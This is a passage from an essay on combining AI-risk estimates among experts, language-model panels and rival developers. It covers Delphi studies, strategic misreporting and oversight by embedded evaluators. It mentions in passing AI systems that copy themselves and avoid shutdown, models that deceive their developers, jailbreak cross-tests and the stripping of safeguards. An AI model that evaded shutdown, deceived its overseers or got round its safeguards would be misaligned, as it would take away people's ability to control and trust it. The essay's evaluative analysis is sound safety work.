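In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) reanalysed the experts' answers and found that the spread of their estimates fell from 0.73 to 0.55 on a relative scale after the meeting. But the experts mentioned the panel's average or other feedback in only 0.6% of their written reasons, compared with about half for language models that answered the same questions. If people move towards a group without writing it down, a facilitator who logs their reasons will miss some of the conformity.

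The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Multiplying the factors compounds these differences. If one expert's estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are each 70% lower than another's, the expected loss is 97% lower.

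The results were similar when the researchers gave the questions to five simulated experts, all run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. A second round did not significantly change the quality of the simulated experts' estimates, so the researchers used only one round.

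Murray and colleagues also tested whether the human experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average. This tendency varied widely between experts, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.8. The researchers treat a high correlation as reasonable because everyone had the same information. That standard would be unfair to C, whose private test could justify an estimate that is both far from the others and fairly certain.

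Ransomware losses can at least be observed, but the estimates assume that attackers have a particular level of AI assistance, and nobody can observe what the same attackers would have done with a different level. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but hope that publishing them will help experts see where they disagree.

### A Delphi with 272 experts

The largest panel covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts in 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Only nine participants reported working for a frontier AI company.

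Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that each risk in their own field might cause over the next five years. The highest level used the same definition of catastrophe as A, B and C, but added intangible harms such as a global collapse of democracy. In later rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers, anonymous comments, and summaries that came from an AI system in at least one case.

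If governments and companies add no new safeguards, the experts' average estimate is a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities and a 21% chance from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. In that case, the average estimate is 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. If governments and companies take "pragmatic" measures, the first two figures each fall to 12%.

It isn't clear what the three rounds contributed, because the paper reports the final averages but not how they changed between rounds. Later questionnaires came with each expert's previous answers filled in, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged. Even after feedback, the experts differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average. Individual experts' estimates, and the true risk, could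 easily lie outside it.

The numbers may be high partly because of who answered. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and each expert rated only the risks they specialise in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also note that their experts have no track record as forecasters, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

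Some of these estimates will become partly checkable in 2030. The panel put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more and the other six at 5% or more. Expected numbers add up even when risks are related, so at least two categories should produce a catastrophe, on average, if nobody adds safeguards. If the risks were independent, the chance of no catastrophe would be 11% at most. If they tended to occur together, it could be as high as 78%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence against the estimates, and the experts could also attribute the result to new safeguards. The researchers did not ask for a joint probability, which would have been easier to test.

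### Months of argument between two camps

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other threats. Participants first forecast alone, then exchanged reasons in teams. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

The AI experts and superforecasters barely converged. At the end of the tournament, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament's estimate as roughly 3%, which is the experts' figure. A regulator who saw only that figure would not know that the superforecasters' was about an eighth as high.

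One possible explanation was that people hadn't engaged deeply enough with AI because it was only one of many topics. In 2023 the institute therefore brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to discuss AI alone for eight weeks. *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates* (2025), by Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

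Neither the concerned group nor the sceptics changed their estimates much. The concerned group finished with a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. When discussion leaves estimates this far apart, the choice of pooling formula matters more than usual. With equal weights, the mean of the two medians is 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 1.7%.

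Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The starting estimates were so far apart that even if a worrying result raised a sceptic's estimate tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%, the gap would shrink by about one point.

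Judging by the cruxes, the camps disagreed less about the next few years than about what would follow. They differed over how quickly AI could transform the world, how well people would respond, and how much evidence an unprecedented claim requires. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity in that time, by causing extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%. Part of their disagreement about the risk by 2100 was therefore about when the harm would happen.

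A and C may therefore fail to converge simply because they started with different general views, so their continued disagreement doesn't prove that either is hiding evidence or arguing in bad faith.

In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's forecasts on questions that had resolved by then. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. For example, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

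This result favours the experts on the speed of AI progress, and the sceptics' low risk estimates were based partly on expecting slower progress. But people who forecast the near-term questions well did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of existential risk than people who forecast them badly. A regulator therefore could not have used accuracy on those questions to decide which camp to believe about extinction.

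### Language models as panellists

A Delphi exercise with people takes months, so Lorenz and Fritz replaced the participants and the facilitator with language models so that a regulator could repeat the exercise whenever new evidence appears. Each panel has five copies of one model, each answering as a different specialist, such as a malware analyst. Another copy summarises the answers, and the panellists then revise their own.

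Lorenz and Fritz tested the panel's accuracy on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The panel predicted how often an AI agent had succeeded, given descriptions of it and the scores of other agents. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the other agents' average was off by 12 to 20 points. This is evidence that the models can estimate benchmark scores, but the panellists answered only once, with no feedback, so the test doesn't show whether a Delphi exercise improves their estimates.

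When the researchers repeated the malware study with GPT-5.1, its estimates differed from Group 1's by five points on average. The two human groups had differed by 16.6 points. Agreement with Group 1 doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was accurate, because Group 2's estimates were just as credible.

In the ransomware study, each panel consisted of different specialists simulated by a single model. Feedback reduced the gap between specialists' answers within a panel from 2.4 points to 0.5, but the gap between two models' answers for the same specialist fell only from 4.8 points to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore suggest judging uncertainty from the spread of first-round answers and the disagreement between models.

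One of the ransomware questions shows how feedback can lead a panellist to abandon a correct answer. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. The researchers wanted to know how AI would change the average payment. Four of the five Claude panellists multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, the average over all victims. The fifth understood the question and said $575,000. The facilitator's summary then reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert's estimate was notably higher. The fifth panellist described itself as an outlier that should moderate its estimate, and lowered it to $275,000.

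The GPT-5.1 panel had the same four-to-one split, but its correct panellist kept its answer and explained that the others were probably mixing two different quantities. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every panellist on both panels started within 6% of $550,000. The human experts had understood the original wording. C could easily end up in the position of the fifth panellist, and a facilitator who passes on only the mean and range would give C no reason to think the others had misread the question.

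In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) propose a different use for simulated panels, in which language models estimate how likely the predictions in a safety case are to be true. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. It might predict, for example, that executives would take a dangerous model offline within a day.

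The researchers tested this with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model, on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus that had already resolved. The copies took on 40 professional roles and answered in up to five rounds. Their pooled forecasts were better calibrated than those of the website's users on these questions, but less extreme. The researchers don't compare the first round with the last, so the benefit of the extra rounds is unknown.

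Two of their rules would work badly for A, B and C. The panel stops once the standard deviation of its estimates is below ten percentage points. The developers' estimates of 1%, 3% and 20% have a standard deviation of 8.5 or 10.4 points, depending on the formula, so they could count as a consensus before the developers had exchanged anything. The final average also gives more weight to panellists whose answers changed less between rounds. Taken literally, this rule would give unlimited weight to a developer that never changed its estimate.

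Combining the separate claims is harder still. Barrett and colleagues examined a small fragment of a safety case, made up of seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reader would need to be 99.3% confident in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would be only 70%. These figures assume that the components are independent, and a case with several separate arguments for the same claim could support higher confidence. O'Hagan's students gave much the same answer for "95% sure" as for "almost sure", so a panel probably couldn't reliably tell 99.3% from 98%.

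### Why nobody can score these estimates in time

Some of these panels estimated rates, such as how often an attacker with certain skills would succeed. Lorenz and Fritz point out that a single success or failure is consistent with a wide range of rates. An estimate for the release of a model's weights concerns one event, but its outcome is known too late and reveals little about the risk, as seen in the Brier scores of A and C.

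If the developers could release many similar models, each with the same independent risk, every release without a catastrophe would slightly favour A's estimate of 1% over C's 20%, by a ratio of 0.99 to 0.80. After 11 such releases, the evidence would favour A over C by ten to one. Favouring A over B, whose estimate is 3%, by the same margin would take 113 releases without a catastrophe. A single catastrophe would favour C over A by 20 to one, but only after the harm had happened.

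Researchers therefore have to judge panels on other questions, such as benchmark scores, events on Metaculus or near-term progress in AI. These questions resolve quickly and often resemble past cases. Estimating the risk of a new, more capable model requires extrapolation, and the simulated panels did worse when they had to extrapolate. On one of the three benchmarks, their largest errors came when the agent they had to predict was better than every agent they had seen.

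Lorenz and Fritz treat accuracy on checkable questions as necessary for trusting an estimator, but acknowledge that it can't prove the other estimates right. A regulator would have good reason to distrust A's 1% estimate if A did badly on practice questions about its models' safeguards. If A did well, the regulator would know that A understands its safeguards, but would still have to judge how likely a failed safeguard is to end in catastrophe.

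## When the estimators are competitors

Unlike most members of these panels, developers A, B and C stand to gain from particular answers. If A wants to publish its model's weights, a low group estimate would make that easier. If C is a few months behind, a high estimate would give it time to catch up. But C may also sincerely believe that the risk is 20%, and an outsider who sees only the number can't tell whether the warning is sincere or self-serving.

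Rivalry can also distort the judgement of a developer that is trying to be honest. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that the safety frameworks of at least six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to risk relative to competitors' models. In practice, a developer might weaken its safeguards if a rival had released an equally capable model with weaker ones. Each developer therefore has a reason to think poorly of its rivals' safeguards. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safety measures and underrate those of others, and that competition could worsen this bias. If a facilitator asked about each company's release separately, A might sincerely estimate 1% for its own model and 10% for C's. Leaving each developer out of the estimate for its own model would reduce this problem.

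### What one false number can do

Suppose the honest estimates are 1%, 3% and 20%, and one developer lies while the other two tell the truth.

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 8% | 3% | 4.1% |
| A says 0.01% | 7.7% | 3% | 0.9% |
| C says 90% | 31.3% | 3% | 12.4% |
| B says 0.01% | 7.0% | 1% | 0.6% |
| B says 90% | 37.0% | 20% | 22.1% |

The mean is easier to push up than down because most of the estimates are already close to zero. The geometric mean of odds is easy to push in either direction. A and C cannot move the median, but B holds the middle estimate and can move it to 1% or 20%. If one of the three estimators lies, the median always stays between the two honest estimates, but this is a weak safeguard when those estimates are so far apart.

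If each developer wanted the group's estimate to be as close as possible to its own belief, no developer could gain by lying if the group used the median. B's belief would already be the median, and A could change the median only by answering above 3%, which would move it further from A's belief of 1%. If the group used the mean, A could bring the result closer to 1% by answering zero. But a developer that wants to release may prefer the lowest possible number whatever it believes. Sealing the estimates doesn't remove the temptation to understate the risk, because doing so can never raise the median.

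Feedback allows a false estimate to affect the result a second way, by shifting the other developers' estimates. Suppose C says 90% in the first round, A and B each move halfway to the mean of 31.3%, and C then switches to its honest estimate of 20%. The final estimates are 16.2%, 17.2% and 20%, with a median of 17.2%. If C had said 20% from the start and A and B had again moved halfway to the mean, the median would have been 5.5%. Wary rivals would probably move less, but they might also ignore a high estimate from C that was sincere.

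Forecasting tournaments discourage lying by scoring the forecasts. If a developer believes the risk is 20% but reports 1%, it can expect a Brier score 0.036 worse than if it told the truth. At a fine of $1 million per point, the lie would cost the developer about $36,000 on average. If the lie secured a release worth $100 million, the fine would have to be about $2.8 billion per point to cancel the gain. The developer might also be unable to pay after a catastrophe.

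### What rivals can believe

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed what an adviser with an interest in the outcome can credibly tell a decision-maker. Their model concerns cheap talk, meaning statements that are free to make and that nobody can check. The further apart the two sides' interests are, the less the adviser can convey.

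Suppose A knows the true risk, and the regulator knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 20%. The regulator wants an accurate estimate, but A wants the regulator's estimate to be two percentage points too low. If the regulator believed A's exact figures, A would report two points less than the true risk. The regulator would learn to add the two points back, and A would then subtract more.

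A can still credibly say whether the risk is above or below 14%. The regulator would then assume 17% or 7%, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the risk is exactly 14%, A wants the regulator to believe 12%, which is equally far from both. A therefore prefers to say "below" when the risk is lower than 14% and "above" when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie. But the regulator can learn nothing from what A says if A wants the estimate to be at least five points too low, or as low as possible.

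David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen studied committees whose members talk before they vote in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006). They showed that under a unanimity rule, members can be expected to reveal everything they know only if they are all certain to want the same thing. Majority rule can support full honesty in some cases where unanimity can't, if members are unsure of one another's preferences.

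The release example suggests why. If every developer has a veto, A risks little by hiding a bad test, because it can still block the release if B and C reveal something alarming. Under majority rule, A has some reason to be honest, because B and C might otherwise rely on its false reassurance and approve a release that A no longer wants. The theory shows only that full honesty is possible under majority rule, and rival developers may know one another's preferences too well to benefit. Still, this is another argument against vetoes, and against consensus discussions in which one refusal blocks the release.

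Developers can also mislead each other without saying anything false. Suppose the initial risk estimate is 2%, each reassuring test halves the odds of catastrophe, and each bad test multiplies them by five. A has run five independent tests, three reassuring and two bad, which together imply a risk of about 6%. If A describes only the three reassuring tests, the evidence A has shared implies a risk of about 0.25%, and anyone who checks those tests will find them sound.

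If B and C knew that A had run five tests, they could infer that the two missing results were bad. Selective evidence works only when others don't know what is missing, so developers could register each test with a neutral body before running it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. A developer could still avoid running a test that it expected to go badly.

### Pay and conformity

Competition can also make people conform, even when they have no reason to lie. In *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019), Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues asked 141 people in 23 groups to locate places on a map of London, such as the area where most of the city's Korean residents live. Everyone answered each of the 16 questions twice. On half of the questions, they saw the average position of their group's first answers before answering again.

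Participants could earn entry into a prize draw, on some questions if their own answer was accurate and on others if the group's average was. When the rewards were individual, people who saw the group's average moved towards it, and the group's combined answer got worse. The researchers put the probability that seeing the average increased the group's error at 99.6%. When the rewards depended on the group, they found little evidence that seeing the average changed either the spread of answers or the error.

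As with the earnings forecasts on Estimize, borrowing from others can help the individual but make the group's average worse. Bazazi and colleagues also mention that people may conform because others will blame them less for a shared mistake. C might lower its estimate for that reason, since a company whose estimate is close to its rivals' is unlikely to take the blame alone.

None of the participants in the experiment gained from a high or low answer, or from beating the others. Theoretical work that Bazazi and colleagues cite suggests that people competing to give the most accurate forecast put less weight on information that everyone has. Developers compete for customers, and the experiment doesn't show how that affects their estimates. Hanea and colleagues likewise leave open whether IDEA's results would hold among people who guard information or seek status.

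### Why developers withhold their reasons

Some of the evidence behind a risk estimate is commercially valuable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information about computing power and training as examples of what the company can't publish. To explain why its model is hard to misuse, developer A might have to describe a training method that took years to develop. Rivals can learn something by testing the model themselves, but as Williams and colleagues point out, the model's behaviour may not reveal every safeguard.

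Other evidence is dangerous to share. If C's failed test shows how to strip a model's safeguards, a full report would show A and B, and anyone who stole the report, how to do it. C could describe the result without the method, but A and B would then find it harder to judge whether the test was sound, which may make C's warning less convincing.

Competition law is a further obstacle. In the United States and the European Union, it restricts agreements between rivals to limit supply, and exchanging commercially sensitive information can also be illegal. If three developers compared estimates and then all held back a product, they could be accused of using safety as a pretext. They could reduce the legal risk by keeping prices and launch dates out of the discussion and making their decisions separately. They might have more protection if a regulator ordered the exercise, depending on the country's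 law.

### What rivals have shared

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* described this as a rare collaboration at a time of fierce competition. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) less well than two of OpenAI's models. According to VentureBeat, the companies also found that general chat models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were susceptible to misuse.

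Rivals that can test each other's models depend less on each other's word and gain less by hiding bad results. But the tests need careful interpretation. OpenAI had designed some of its prompts to exploit weaknesses in its own models, so those prompts could easily miss weaknesses in Claude. In one jailbreak test, Claude matched OpenAI's o3 model only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. The companies tested how models behave in difficult situations and did not estimate how likely real-world harm was. They also tested models that were already public, whereas a decision to release weights may concern a model that no rival has seen.

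The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, provides another channel. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. C could use such an agreement to warn A and B about its failed test.

In late 2026 developers began giving outsiders much deeper access. Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

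A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each with a narrower task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to the group's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

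Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

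Many safety researchers think these arrangements fall far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In December, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

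### Evaluators as facilitators

An evaluator that works inside several companies could check whether A and B had counted the same test twice without showing either company the other's files. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR (2025) proposed regular assessments of the risk of losing control of AI, in which it would assess each participating company and combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry. This is close to what a facilitator would do for A, B and C, except that METR would make the judgements itself.

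METR has also used unpublished evidence to review Anthropic's risk assessments. For one risk report, METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a later report, METR (2026) saw the unredacted text and judged whether Anthropic's stated reasons for the redactions were good. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the risks from automated research, its evidence included five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

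Independence is harder to establish. METR acknowledges that the companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers measure use of their models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. These ties don't show that METR's conclusions are wrong, but B and C would have reason to object if the facilitator were much closer to A than to them.

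Unequal access could cause a subtler bias. If evaluators could examine almost anything inside A but only one training run inside C, they would probably find more problems at A, even if its models were no more dangerous. The facilitator should therefore report what it could not examine at each company. It would also need permission to pass evidence on, because an agreement that lets an evaluator publish conclusions about A may not let it describe A's unpublished tests to B.

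A facilitator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for thieves. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and attackers later probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

It might be better to have evaluators inside each company check the evidence and a regulator or another neutral body run the rounds. Each evaluator would then have less power and know fewer secrets, although the neutral body would still depend on the evaluators' summaries.

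### A combined procedure for A, B and C

Several of the methods could work together in one procedure. Researchers have tested some of its parts, mostly on people who were not rivals, but nobody appears to have tested the whole, so the procedure below is only an illustration.

The developers have agreed not to release if the pooled estimate exceeds 5%. Before anyone gives an estimate, the neutral body fixes the wording of the question, the rule for missing answers and the formula, for which it chooses the median. Nobody can then pick a formula to suit the numbers, and neither A nor C can move the result simply by exaggerating its own estimate. But the median gives considerable power to whoever gives the middle estimate, and the developers may have lobbied for a formula they expected to favour them.

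Each developer also gives its embedded evaluator a list of every relevant test it has run, including unfinished ones. The evaluator compares the list with the developer's internal records. This makes it harder for the developer to present only the reassuring tests, but the evaluator can still miss tests outside its access and can't report on tests the developer chose not to run.

The developers then submit sealed first-round estimates of 1%, 3% and 20%, each with a rationale. Sealing prevents them from copying a rival or waiting to see the other numbers, but not from lying or agreeing beforehand what to say. The median is 3%, so the release would go ahead if the procedure ended here.

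Next, the neutral body circulates the evidence but keeps the estimates secret. The developers learn that A and B relied on the same public evaluation, and that C removed a model's safeguards in two days during an unpublished test. The evaluator inside C confirms the result without revealing the method. A responds that its model has a safeguard that C did not test. The developers can't drift towards estimates they haven't seen, so a false 90% from C could not raise its rivals' estimates. The neutral body can still ask C privately whether it understood the question.

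This step brings out private evidence and reduces double counting, but it gives the neutral body and the evaluators a lot of influence. A careless summary could mislead all three developers, and a mistake in C's test that the evaluator missed could now affect everyone's estimate. Hiding the numbers also prevents A and B from knowing how seriously C takes its own result.

The developers send private second-round estimates of 4%, 7% and 15%. The median is now 7%, which blocks the release. B could change its mind without conceding anything in front of its rivals, and nobody had to bargain over a common number. But privacy doesn't remove B's commercial interests. If B believed the risk was 7% and reported 3%, the median would be 4%, and the release would go ahead.

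Adding independent estimators would reduce B's power. Suppose two of them took part in both rounds and finished at 6% and 8%. With honest developers, the median of the five final estimates would still be 7%. If B reported 3% instead, the median would fall only to 6%, and the release would remain blocked. The independent estimators would need to see the same evidence as the developers, and the developers should not choose them.

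Finally, the neutral body applies the formula and publishes both rounds of estimates, with the reasons for each change and a description of anything it had to redact. Readers can see that the median rose from 3% to 7% and that C's test contributed to the increase. They can also apply the checks for estimates that converged without new evidence, and compare each developer's estimates with its other statements. But publishing the estimates before the decision would invite public pressure on whichever company gave the middle one.

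Publication could also discourage honesty. Williams and colleagues warn that a company that acknowledges a risk and later weakens its safeguards will find it harder to argue in court that any harm was unforeseeable. C's lawyers might therefore advise against putting 20% in writing. The law could protect participating companies, for example by preventing claimants from using the estimates against them, but this would also protect a company that released a model it privately considered dangerous.

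The procedure also can't make a developer keep its promise to respect the result. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if other well-resourced companies in several countries stop at the same time under verifiable terms. Their proposals don't define what would trigger a pause. A joint estimate above an agreed limit could serve as the trigger, but each developer would have even more to gain from misreporting its own estimate.
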